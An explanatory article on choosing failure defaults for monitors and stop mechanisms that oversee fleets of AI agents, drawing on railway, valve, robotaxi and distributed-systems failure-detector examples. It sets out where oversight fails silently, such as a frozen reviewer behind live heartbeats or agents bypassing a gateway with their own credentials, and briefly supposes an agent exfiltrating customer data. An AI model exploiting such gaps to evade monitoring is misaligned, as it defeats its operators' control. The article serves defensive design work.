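# Fail-safe and fail-deadly defaults in automated AI monitoring and response

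## What the words mean and what a monitoring pipeline contains

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as running a command or editing a file, with little human involvement in each step. A company that runs agents can pair them with a monitor, a program (often an AI model itself) that reviews what the agents do. Like other software, monitors can crash, lose their network connection or fall behind. A system's default is what it does when an expected signal or decision does not arrive, for example when a monitor stops responding while an agent is working. Every system has a default, and if nobody chose it, it depends on how the code happens to handle errors.

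### Halt, continue or act

The system can halt the agent or let it continue unwatched. It can also act on its own, for instance by restarting the monitor, cancelling the agent's passwords or wiping the machine the agent runs on. Four terms describe these choices:

- Fail-closed: if a check does not answer, the system blocks the action that the check guards.
- Fail-open: if a check does not answer, the guarded action goes ahead.
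- Fail-deadly: on failure or silence, the system launches a forceful or hard-to-reverse action. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where it describes forces set up to retaliate even if nobody is left to give the order.
- Fail-safe: on failure, the system moves to the state that its designers judged least harmful in advance.

Fail-closed and fail-open describe what happens to a single action, while fail-safe is a judgment about harm. Halting an agent is not always the safest choice, because an agent halfway through moving a customer database may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. Failing closed is also narrower than halting, because an agent whose risky command is blocked can still read files if no check covers reading.

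Published definitions of fail-safe leave the choice of safe state to the designer. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), a guide to industrial controls, defines a fail-safe system as one that reaches a safe state, and stays safe, when a part loses the energy that drives it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *fail safe* defines the term as a way of ending functions that prevents damage to specified data, property or lives, even if the failure still causes a security compromise. Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* reproduces a NIST security control that applies, among other cases, when critical components lose contact with each other. The procedures include alerting operators and telling them what to do, which may be to shut processes down, restart the system, call somebody or do nothing.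 A company's fail-safe procedure could therefore be to leave its AI agents running and tell an engineer.

### Doors and valves

A door lock's default can be safe and insecure at once. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a buildings bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, defines a fail-safe lock as one that is unlocked when it has no power and a fail-secure lock as one that is locked. An exit with an electromagnetic lock typically unlocks in a power cut, so people can get out but a thief can also get in.

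Many fire doors have fail-secure locks, which stay locked when the power fails, rather than fail-safe locks, which unlock. NIH requires the fail-secure kind wherever a fire-rated door has an electric strike (the powered catch that holds the latch), in line with the US fire code. Locksmith Ledger's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure* explains that the door must stay latched to slow the spread of smoke and flames, and adds that a building that unlocks at every power failure endangers the people in it. A push on a panic bar can still open a fail-secure lock from inside, because the label describes only the side of the door that needs a key. At NIH, the fire marshal has authority over life safety and a separate division has authority over security, and whoever specifies a lock must coordinate with both.

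An AI monitor's default can protect some people and harm others. Blocking an unwatched coding agent protects the company's systems from the agent, but if the agent was repairing an outage, the block also prolongs the outage for customers.

With valves, the confusion comes from the word "open". LANL gives the example of a valve that feeds a heat exchanger in which high temperature is the danger. If the valve carries steam, it should close when it loses its air supply; if it carries refrigerant, it should open. So a valve that fails open can be the safe choice, picked because the engineer wants the refrigerant to flow. A check that fails open lets an unreviewed action through, which its designer rarely wants but may accept to keep a service running. According to *Valve Actuators*, a page from a nuclear power training handbook, a valve with two solenoids (electromagnets that move it) typically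 fails "as is", staying where it was when the power went out. Letting an agent continue is only superficially similar, because the agent takes another action a few seconds later.

### The dead-man handle

A dead-man switch is a device that acts when a person or system stops giving a signal. On the Tangara, a passenger train in New South Wales, the driver had to keep the power handle twisted or hold a foot pedal in its middle position. Releasing both cut the power and applied the emergency brakes at once, so nobody had to work out whether the driver had fainted. This arrangement is fail-safe because a stopped train is usually safe. The same switch wired to a bomb would be fail-deadly, because losing the signal would set off the bomb.

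The device measures pressure, however, which its designers took as evidence of a conscious driver. On 31 January 2003 a Tangara train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, accelerated under full power and overturned at about 117 km/h on a curve with a 60 km/h limit. The crash killed the driver and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found a high probability that a medical condition had incapacitated the driver shortly after departure. The dead-man equipment worked correctly when investigators tested it afterwards, but the driver weighed about 118 kg. When police volunteers of the same build feigned unconsciousness in a simulator, the weight of their legs alone held the pedal in position. A driving instructor had reported the problem in November 1988, the year the trains entered service.

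Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose by wedging a signal flag between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled at random, although maintenance staff may have made some of the marks.

One remedy is to require the driver to keep changing the controls rather than just hold down a handle. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2018) defines an alerter as a device that sounds and flashes alarms if the driver's use of the controls does not change within a set time, then brakes the train to a stop if the driver still does not respond. According to an analysis cited by the NSW Ministry of Transport, a similar device would have prevented the Waterfall crash. The ministry still declined to treat it as a full substitute for the handle, because a train elsewhere could reach overturning speed before the shortest warning cycle ended. US rules let the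 railroad set the length of the cycle, but *49 C.F.R. § 238.237 Automated monitoring* requires the railroad to take maximum train speed into account and document its reasons.

### Permission as the starting point

Computer security has a similar rule. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles, including fail-safe defaults, which reads "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, a program gets access only if some rule grants it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Saltzer had made the same argument in an earlier paper, calling a default of no permission "more fail-safe".

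They argue that designers of a large system will overlook some of the objects in it and make mistakes, and that some mistakes are easier to notice than others. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse somebody who should have access, and that person complains. If the mechanism works by prohibition, a bug tends to let somebody in, and the error can last much longer because normal use may never reveal it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency.

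The argument carries over to AI agents fairly well. Engineers soon notice when a blocked agent stops producing work, but an unmonitored agent looks just like a monitored one. However, the original principle concerns whether to grant access, and a monitor often fails in the middle of a task. Saltzer and Schroeder raised a similar problem but did not settle it: what to do when an owner withdraws permission for a file that somebody is using. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, and cutting the user off may cause severe disruption. They also counted denial of use as a security violation, alongside theft and tampering, so refusing by default can do harm even in their own terms. They offered all eight of their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

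### The pipeline, link by link

A hypothetical company runs 200 coding agents. Each acts about every 5 seconds, so together they take about 40 actions a second. One shared monitor reviews all of them, and one engineer is on call. Every 10 seconds the monitor sends a heartbeat, a regular message showing that its sender is still working. Between heartbeats, the agents take about 400 actions.

The chain begins with the agent. A silent agent makes no tool calls. A few seconds of silence does not necessarily indicate a fault, because the agent may have finished or may be waiting for a slow test to run. If all 200 agents stop together, a shared fault is more likely. An agent's silence is mostly harmless, but a command it has already started can keep running after the agent crashes.

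Each tool call then passes through a tool gateway, a program between the agents and the tools that can hold or refuse calls. If the gateway stops responding, calls hang or return errors, so the system fails closed, provided the agents have no other way to reach the tools. An agent that has its own password for the code repository can bypass the gateway and continue unchecked. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access, including those during start-up, recovery and maintenance.

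The effect of a silent monitor depends on how the company has connected it. In one arrangement, the gateway holds each action until the monitor approves it. If the monitor crashes, it produces no approvals, and the gateway's default determines whether the action proceeds. In the other, actions proceed at once while the monitor reads a log of them and raises an objection if something looks wrong. A crashed monitor raises no objections, just like a working monitor that has found nothing wrong. This second arrangement is the design by prohibition that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. All 200 agents share the monitor, so a crash affects them all at once.

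LANL describes the industrial version of the same fault. A sensor sends a stronger signal as a vessel gets hotter. If the signal disappears, the controller treats the loss as a low temperature and adds heat, and the high-temperature alarm does not sound. A monitor that scores each action for risk can fail in the same way if the software records a missing score as zero. Where high readings are dangerous, LANL recommends reversing the sensor, so that the signal weakens as the danger grows and a broken wire registers as an emergency. An alarm for a weak signal is a poorer fix because it catches a sudden loss but misses a gradual one. In AI monitoring, a gradual loss would be a monitor that still responds but reviews fewer and fewer of the 40 actions a second.

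The heartbeat distinguishes a monitor that has nothing to report from one that has stopped working. When the heartbeat stops, the monitor may have crashed, but the receiver or the network between them may equally have failed. A monitor that fails while its heartbeat continues is harder to spot. This can happen when one part of the monitor sends heartbeats and another reviews actions, because the reviewing part can freeze on its own. The heartbeats then do not show that actions are being reviewed, just as the legs on the Tangara's pedal did not show that the driver was alert.

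An alert is a message that tells a person about a problem. An engineer who receives no alerts overnight cannot tell whether nothing went wrong or the alerting service failed. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, from oversight, which detects failures, repairs them or sets policy. They class alerts of this kind as oversight because people step in only after a warning. They argue that oversight meant to prevent harm ultimately depends on control. In the example company, an alert therefore prevents harm only if the engineer responds to it and has a working way to stop the agents.

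The on-call engineer may be asleep, out of reach or busy with another alarm. The system can't distinguish these cases, because in each one it receives no reply to its alert. If the agents keep running, they take about 12,000 more actions in five minutes without a reply. A reply doesn't guarantee that the engineer has exercised judgment. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person merely approves a decision that the software has already made, which gives a largely automated process "a veneer of human oversight". If an engineer approves every request without assessing it, the system has no signal that anything is missing.

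The last part of the pipeline is the stop mechanism, which halts the agents, for example by ending their processes or cancelling their passwords. Because it isn't used in normal operation, it gives no regular signal, and a fault can stay hidden until somebody needs it. If the engineer sends a stop command and receives no confirmation, the agents may have stopped and the confirmation may have been lost, or the command may never have arrived and all 200 agents may still be working.

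## Choosing the state a system falls back to

A system that obeys a stop command can still end up in a dangerous condition. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, because an airliner cannot safely shut down in flight. A fail-safe default therefore needs a safe state, a condition in which the system can stay without doing much harm. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk AI system to a halt "in a safe state". However, *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, points out that such rules rarely settle what counts as a safe state.

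A state that is safe at first can also become unsafe over time. On the evening of 5 July 2013, a railway engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire later that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions, and the air pressure slowly leaked away. The train began to roll just before 1 a.m. and derailed in the centre of the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

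### Four questions

Designers can choose a safe state by answering four questions for each type of task before an agent starts it:

1. What is in progress? For an agent, the list includes running commands, unfinished database changes, scheduled jobs and any other agents it has started.
2. What would an interruption leave behind? Half a copied file is a nuisance that somebody can delete. A payment that stops after the debit but before the credit leaves a customer's money missing.
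3. Who depends on the service? A long halt costs little if nobody is waiting for the result, and a great deal if the agent is restoring a hospital's booking system.
4. How long does the stopped state stay harmless, and what keeps it that way? At Lac-Mégantic it stayed harmless only while the air brakes held their pressure.

Which fallback state is safer can change from one minute to the next. Designers therefore need to mark the points where a task can stop cleanly and set a time limit for reaching the next one. If the system can't reach a clean point within that limit, it must either stop the task partway through or let the agent continue unmonitored. Designers can weigh those two harms better in advance than an engineer can during an incident.

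### An escalator, a chemical plant and a railway

Perez compares machines by what a stop does to their surroundings. An escalator is an easy case because almost any stop is acceptable. A bystander can see the danger, and pressing the red button nearly always makes riders safer. An emergency stop is abrupt, so a needless one can still injure riders. For ordinary halts, Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" that slowed the steps over as much as 60 inches. Failing to stop is usually worse. In February 2026, riders near Boston walked past a man for more than 20 minutes while an escalator tightened his shirt around his throat. Nobody pressed the button, and he died ten days later. An agent that only searches documents is similar to an escalator, since the company can end it at any moment and lose only the search.

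A chemical plant has to shut down in a set order. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so a sudden loss of power can cause the explosion or leak that operators wanted to prevent. Automatic systems bring the process to a defined safe state step by step. US law also allows for this, since a court order halting a dangerous operation cannot exclude the workers needed to stop it safely. Similarly, a company that cancels all of an agent's passwords at once may lock out the program that would have undone a half-finished change.

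A train that halts between stations is in the path of the next one. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the following driver. On current British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. Similarly, if an AI agent halts while holding a lock on a shared file, the other agents that need the file wait or fail.

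### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

Machine builders have standard names for different ways of stopping. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

- Category 0: the machine loses power immediately and comes to rest however it can.
- Category 1: the machine uses its power to stop in a controlled way, then loses power.
- Category 2: the machine stops in a controlled way and keeps its power.

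A category 0 stop may let a robot arm holding a heavy part sag or swing. A category 1 stop brings the arm to rest, locks its brakes and turns off the power. A category 2 stop uses the motors to hold the arm in position, so the arm could move again if its controls failed. Machinery standards allow only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

The categories apply fairly directly to AI agents. Killing an agent's process is a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the agent finishes its current step and saves its place, and then its passwords are revoked. Pausing an agent while its process and passwords stay live is a category 2 stop, which has the same weakness here as it does with the robot arm.

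A controlled stop takes time, and an agent may use that time to do harm. If the system can kill agents still running after 30 seconds, that limit allows up to 1,200 further actions at the example company's rate of 40 a second. The delay is usually worth it if the monitor has merely crashed. If the monitor has reported an agent copying customer data to an unknown server, the company should kill that agent at once and repair the unfinished work later.

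### Driverless cars

Driverless-car companies have also had to choose fallback states for cars on public roads. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from two investigation reports. The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 seconds later with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second after that, it began to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. It stopped after 8.8 seconds because its software detected a slipping wheel; otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its response, estimated that the car dragged her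 about 20 feet.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), its driving software fell back to either pulling over out of traffic or staying put after a collision, depending on the type of collision. In the crash that led to the recall, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that the updated version would have stayed put.

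The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman objects to the name because the term means only a stable stopped condition, which may not carry the lowest possible risk. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving after a collision. The wait blocks a lane, and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, found in an earlier investigation of Cruise that immobilised vehicles can themselves increase the risk of a crash. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded taxis may have pushed Cruise towards moving quickly. Waiting is still better for the first seconds after an impact, because the car can always move later, whereas moving at once could cause an irreversible injury.

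Stopping can also cause trouble when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco and affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

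Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. After the outage, it began giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is hard if the remote-assistance system treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen cars blocking roads after an earthquake or fire.

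The example company could face the same kind of backlog. If all 200 agents ask the on-call engineer for approval at once and each request takes a minute, the last agent waits three hours and 20 minutes.

A similar mass stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped in the road, according to a police officer quoted by Reuters (2026), and the police blamed a "system failure". *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, traced the failure to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform. Losing the connection triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot, even on ring roads. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and the car's emergency button brought no effective help. The police reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility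 at scale* described videos of other vehicles running into the stopped cars.

Baidu had still not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so the cloud explanation is unconfirmed. It does fit what a customer-service worker told one stranded passenger, that there was a network fault. A draft Chinese national standard requires a driverless car to handle a lost connection using its own on-board systems. An AI agent's fallback also needs to work without a connection, because a gateway that relies on a remote server to choose its fallback state can't reach that server when the network fails.

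A stopped car can also become harder to move. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars sat in San Francisco traffic until some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Before a storm that November, Waymo took some of its cars off the road and then paused the service, but at least two still got stuck, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Winding down early leaves fewer vehicles to strand. A company that expects its AI monitor to go offline for maintenance can likewise stop assigning new tasks an hour before.

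### What a stopped agent leaves behind

Databases offer some protection against interruptions. A program can group several changes into a transaction, which the database applies completely or not at all, so a crash halfway through leaves the data unchanged. But a long job usually consists of many transactions, so an interruption can still leave it half done, and rolling back a transaction doesn't undo an email or a payment that an agent has already sent.

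Scheduled jobs are easy to forget when stopping an agent. If the agent has told the operating system to run a command at 2 a.m., the command runs even if the agent no longer exists. Perez argues that a clean stop has to close each scheduled task and each instruction already sent, one by one.

An agent may also have started sub-agents to do parts of its task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that terminating only the parent agent can leave its sub-agents running with nobody in charge of them. The report's main remedy is recursive shutdown, in which an agent that receives a stop signal passes it to its sub-agents, which pass it to theirs.

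The parent should first stop launching sub-agents, or it may replace the ones that have just shut down. It should then send the signal, wait for each sub-agent to confirm, and exit last. A crashed parent can't pass on any signal, so the platform running the agents needs its own record of which agent started which.

As a backstop, Reid and colleagues recommend giving every agent a limited lifespan, after which it shuts down automatically. With a 15-minute limit, an orphaned sub-agent that acts every 5 seconds can take at most 180 more actions. The limit has to suit the task, because 15 minutes would cut off a legitimate job that needs an hour. Passwords that expire unless somebody renews them offer similar protection but leave the process running. To contain the damage if the other measures fail, Reid and colleagues also suggest capping the number of sub-agents, their rate of requests to other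 software and their use of computing resources.

### A ladder of fallback states

There are several useful states between full operation and a dead process. Perez distinguishes soft stops, which take away an agent's permissions or tools, from hard stops, which revoke its identity and authorisations. Reid and colleagues want human reviewers to be able to pause a workflow, revoke tool access, undo staged actions or force manual operation, as well as stop an agent outright. A company could arrange its options roughly from mildest to most severe:

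| Fallback state | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The agent can keep investigating a fault or preparing a plan. | It can still read secrets and may be able to send them elsewhere. |
| No external access | Data and commands cannot leave the company's network. | The agent can still damage anything it can reach inside. |
| Manual approval | Urgent work continues, and a person sees each risky step. | Requests pile up, and a tired engineer may approve them unread. |
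| Paused with state saved | The agent can resume where it stopped, and engineers can inspect what it was doing. | File locks stay in place, and the saved plan goes out of date. |
| Credentials revoked | The company can cut off an agent whose process it cannot reach. | Open connections may survive, and the agent can no longer undo its changes. |
| Process killed | The process ends almost at once, whatever the agent was doing. | Unsaved work disappears, while sub-agents and scheduled jobs carry on. |

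The order is approximate, and a company can combine states. For example, read-only access with no external connection prevents the leak that read-only access alone allows.

None of these states should depend on the agent agreeing to it. Perez notes that a model can act only through the program that runs it, and that ordinary software measures can stop this program whatever the model outputs. In the example company, the tool gateway can refuse every write command without sending the agent any instruction.

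Different agents can also fall back to different states. Suppose the monitor crashes while 150 of the 200 agents are writing routine code, 45 are only reading and five are fixing a customer-facing outage. The company could pause the 150 at their next safe stopping point, limit the 45 to read-only access and require manual approval for the five. If each of the five sends one request that takes a minute to review, the engineer clears the queue in five minutes.

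### An agent interrupted during a database migration

Suppose one of the company's agents is copying 6 million customer records from an old database table to a new one. It starts at 1:00 a.m. and copies 10,000 records every 5 seconds, each batch as a single transaction, so the copy should take 50 minutes. The website keeps using the old table during the copy. The agent has started a sub-agent to check the copies and scheduled a job to delete the old table at 2:00 a.m. At 1:20 the monitor stops responding. The new table now holds 2.4 million records, and the other 3.6 million exist only in the old one.

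Killing the process does no immediate damage, because the database discards any unfinished batch and the website keeps working. But at 2:00 the scheduled job deletes the old table, which holds the only live copy of 3.6 million records. The company would have to restore them from a backup, if it has a recent one.

Cancelling the agent's database password may achieve even less. Many databases check a password only when a program first connects, so the agent could keep copying over its open connection while the engineer believes it has stopped. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that changing permissions mid-task has to interrupt the agent, because a check at the start is not enough. The deletion job may also run under a separate account with its own password.

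Letting the agent finish would mean another 30 minutes and 360 unreviewed actions. That might be tolerable if the gateway allowed only the copying command. A better fallback is to pause the agent at the end of its current batch, which takes a few seconds. The system then records that batch 240 is complete, shuts down the sub-agent, cancels the deletion job and alerts the engineer.

The pause doesn't harm customers while the old table stays in place, but the copies go out of date. If 1,000 customers an hour change their details, the agent will already have copied the records of about 400 of them. By 9 a.m. around 3,000 copies would be wrong, and the agent would need to copy those records again before the website could use the new table.

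Pausing would be a poor choice half an hour later, at 1:50, when the agent blocks new orders for two minutes while it switches the website to the new table. A pause then would halt sales until the engineer woke up. The company could instead run a short, pre-tested script that points the website back to the old table and reopens orders. That works only until new orders go into the new table, because switching back would then lose them. From then on, the safe course is to stay on the new table. The company can keep the old table until a person approves its deletion, since it only takes up storage space.

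## Noticing that a signal is lost: heartbeats, watchdogs and timeouts

In the migration example, the monitor stopped responding at 1:20, but the system could not pause the agent until it detected the failure. A crashed monitor can't report its own crash, so another part of the system has to infer it after a set period of silence, called the timeout. If the timeout is too short, the system halts healthy agents whenever the network drops a few messages, and if it is too long, agents keep working unmonitored after a crash.

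### How the checks work

The example company's monitor numbers its heartbeats, and a receiver such as the tool gateway records when each one arrives. The timeout is how long the receiver waits without a heartbeat before it treats the signal as lost. A timeout alone doesn't show what has failed, and heartbeats can continue after the monitor's reviewing code has frozen.

With polling, the receiver checks whether the monitor is running by sending it a request and waiting for a reply. A reply shows that messages can travel in both directions, whereas a heartbeat tests only one. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a proposed standard for how AI agents report their status, points out that polling traffic grows with the number of agents times the number of observers. Three dashboards that each poll 200 agents send 600 requests a round. Polls also miss anything that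 starts and ends between two of them, and a web server may return "OK" without checking the program behind it.

A hardware watchdog is a timer circuit inside the computer that counts down from, for example, 30 seconds. The monitor has to reset the count before it reaches zero. If the monitor freezes, the circuit restarts the computer. The watchdog needs no network, so lost messages can't set it off. But it can't detect a broken network, because a monitor that has lost its connection keeps resetting the count while none of its objections reach the gateway. It also can't detect a program stuck in a loop that includes the reset.

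A windowed watchdog catches many such loops because it accepts a reset only within a set period, for instance 8 to 12 seconds after the last one. A program stuck in a fast loop resets the watchdog too early, which makes it restart the machine. The watchdog misses faults that don't affect timing. For example, a monitor that has loaded an empty rule file can approve every action while still resetting the watchdog on time.

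In a challenge-response check, the receiver sends the monitor a different question each time and must get the right answer before a deadline. The simplest question is a random number for the monitor to send back, which prevents an old recorded reply from passing as a new one. But this tests only the part of the monitor's program that replies. A stronger check uses a question that the monitor can answer only by doing its real job.

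### Slow or dead?

None of these checks can prove that a distant component has failed. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) studies networks with no upper limit on how long a message or a step of computation can take. Silence on such a network never proves a crash, because the next message may still be on its way. The paper traces several impossibility results to the difficulty of telling a crashed program from one that is only "very slow". Real networks have typical delays but seldom a guaranteed maximum, so a longer silence makes a crash more likely but not certain.

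Chandra and Toueg therefore accepted that a failure detector will make mistakes and described it by two properties. Completeness means the detector eventually suspects every program that has crashed. Accuracy limits how often it suspects programs that are still running. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a detector that always suspects everything is complete and one that never suspects anything is accurate.

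"Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems" proves that a group of computers can agree on a decision even if their failure detectors make infinitely many mistakes, as long as most of the computers keep working and at least one of those eventually stops being falsely suspected of having crashed. If the detectors are less accurate than that, the group may never decide, but its members won't reach conflicting decisions. AI monitoring can aim for the same property, so that a mistaken timeout causes a delay but doesn't corrupt data.

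In practice, most detectors rely on timeouts. Chandra and Toueg describe one that lengthens its timeout whenever a component it suspected of crashing sends another message. This prevents some repeated mistakes, but a monitor that really has crashed can then go unnoticed for longer, so a company using this detector for AI agents would need to cap the timeout. They also mention Isis, an earlier system that made wrong suspicions true by forcing the suspected program to crash. A company that kills every agent whose heartbeat stops is using the same method, and may leave a migration half-finished.

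### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, measured the tradeoff between speed and accuracy in three main ways: how long the detector takes to notice a crash, how much time passes between its mistakes, and how long each mistake lasts. Detectors with the same overall accuracy can differ in important ways. In one of their examples, two detectors are both right 75% of the time, but one makes four times as many mistakes, each a quarter as long. The detector with more mistakes would be much worse for a company that halts its agents at every mistake.

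The usual timer has a flaw because it restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives. If one heartbeat arrives unusually fast, the timer for the next starts early and may run out before the next one has had its normal time to arrive. If the last heartbeat before a crash is badly delayed, the detector registers the crash late by the same amount.

They based each deadline on when the heartbeat was due to leave the sender, which requires the two computers' clocks to agree. The longest possible detection time then depends only on the interval between heartbeats and the allowance for delay, regardless of network conditions. They proved that no other detector with the same heartbeat rate and the same limit on detection time is right more of the time.

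The proof assumes that the program doing the watching never crashes. In the example company, the gateway that receives the monitor's heartbeats can itself crash, so something else has to watch the gateway. A hardware watchdog is a reasonable place to end this chain because it is far simpler than the software it watches.

### How many missed heartbeats?

Suppose the company's monitor sends a separate heartbeat every 10 seconds to each of the 200 machines that run the agents. A machine pauses its agent after k heartbeats in a row fail to arrive. The network loses 1% of heartbeats, independently of one another. A false trip is a halt or other action triggered when nothing dangerous has happened, such as a pause while the monitor is working normally.

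A false trip starts with one heartbeat that arrives, followed by k that don't. The probability of this sequence is 0.99 × 0.01ᵏ, and each link carries about 3.15 million heartbeats a year.

| Missed heartbeats before a pause (k) | False trips per link | False trips across 200 links | Time to notice a real crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 312 a year | 171 a day | 10–20 seconds |
| 3 | 3.1 a year | 1.7 a day | 20–30 seconds |
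| 4 | 0.03 a year | 6 a year | 30–40 seconds |

The time to notice a crash varies because the monitor may crash just before a heartbeat is due or just after sending one. With k = 3, each agent takes four to six unwatched actions before its machine pauses it, or 800 to 1,200 across the company. Waiting for a fourth miss adds two actions per agent and cuts false trips from about 620 a year to six. The longer wait is worthwhile for agents writing routine code. For an agent that can move money, the company could keep the shorter wait and accept more pauses.

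Chen and colleagues worked through a similar case, also with 1% loss and with an average delay of 0.02 seconds. They wanted to detect a crash within 30 seconds while making at most one mistake a month on average. Their method gave a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds. With an interval of exactly 10 seconds, only two heartbeats could arrive before the 30-second limit forced a decision, and their formulas then give a mistake about every 28 hours. The slightly shorter interval leaves just under a tenth of a second for a third heartbeat to arrive.

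### When losses come in bursts

The table depends heavily on the assumption that losses are independent. Sotoma and Madeira (2003), in *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts*, point out that wide-area networks very commonly lose messages in bursts, and that Chen and colleagues' model uses only the average loss. Sotoma and Madeira replaced the average with the probability of each burst length. In simulations, their model did better than the original on networks with bursts and about as well on networks without them.

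Suppose the network still loses 1% of heartbeats overall, but after one loss, the next heartbeat has a 50% chance of being lost too. With k = 3, false trips on each link rise from 3.1 a year to about 3,900, or nearly 11 a day. Requiring one more miss before a trip now only halves that number, instead of dividing it by 100. To get back to about four a year, the machine would have to wait for 13 misses, which takes more than two minutes.

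Bursts can also hit every link at once. If a shared network switch restarts once a month and drops all traffic for 40 seconds, each machine misses four heartbeats and all 200 agents pause. The independent model predicts six false trips a year across the company at k = 4, while the switch alone causes 2,400. Waiting for a fifth miss would prevent the trips caused by the switch.

Sending heartbeats more often doesn't solve the problem. If the monitor sent one every second and the machines still paused after three misses, any interruption of about three seconds would cause a false trip. Chen and colleagues note that losses are independent only if the heartbeats are far enough apart, and that the gap needed depends on the system.

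A company can learn how its own network behaves by recording how many heartbeats go missing in a row over several weeks, including nights and maintenance periods. Chen and colleagues also suggest recalculating the settings from recent heartbeats, because an office network may behave differently in working hours than at night.

### Two timeout rules for AI agents

The Agent Status Protocol is a draft from October 2026, at version 0.1. Agents send short status messages to a server, which passes them on to dashboards and other programs. Each agent declares its own heartbeat interval, from 1 to 300 seconds. If the server receives nothing from the agent for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent "unreachable". Any other message from the agent counts as a heartbeat, but other programs' reports about the agent do not. Gosmar and colleagues chose 2.5 to allow for one lost heartbeat plus some variation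 in delay, and the server must not use a figure below 2.

With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the limit is 25 seconds. Two heartbeats are missing by then, so the rule corresponds to k = 2 in the table, which gives 171 false trips a day across 200 agents at 1% independent loss. The real number should be much lower, because the protocol runs over HTTP, which normally resends lost data. Even so, a company that pauses agents automatically may want to wait 3.5 intervals, while 2.5 is fine for turning a dashboard light yellow. An agent that declares the maximum interval of 300 seconds can be silent for 12.5 minutes before the server reacts, long enough for 150 actions at the example company's pace.

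The draft also covers agents that are running but making no progress. An agent can include a progress counter in its heartbeats, which it must increase after each completed step, such as a call to a model or a tool. If the counter doesn't rise within a time the agent has declared while a task is in progress, the server marks the agent "stalled". Tasks waiting for a person's approval don't count, and the time limit can differ between agents, since generating a video takes longer than writing a sentence. Gosmar and colleagues also recommend sending heartbeats from the agent's main work loop, so that they stop if the work stops.

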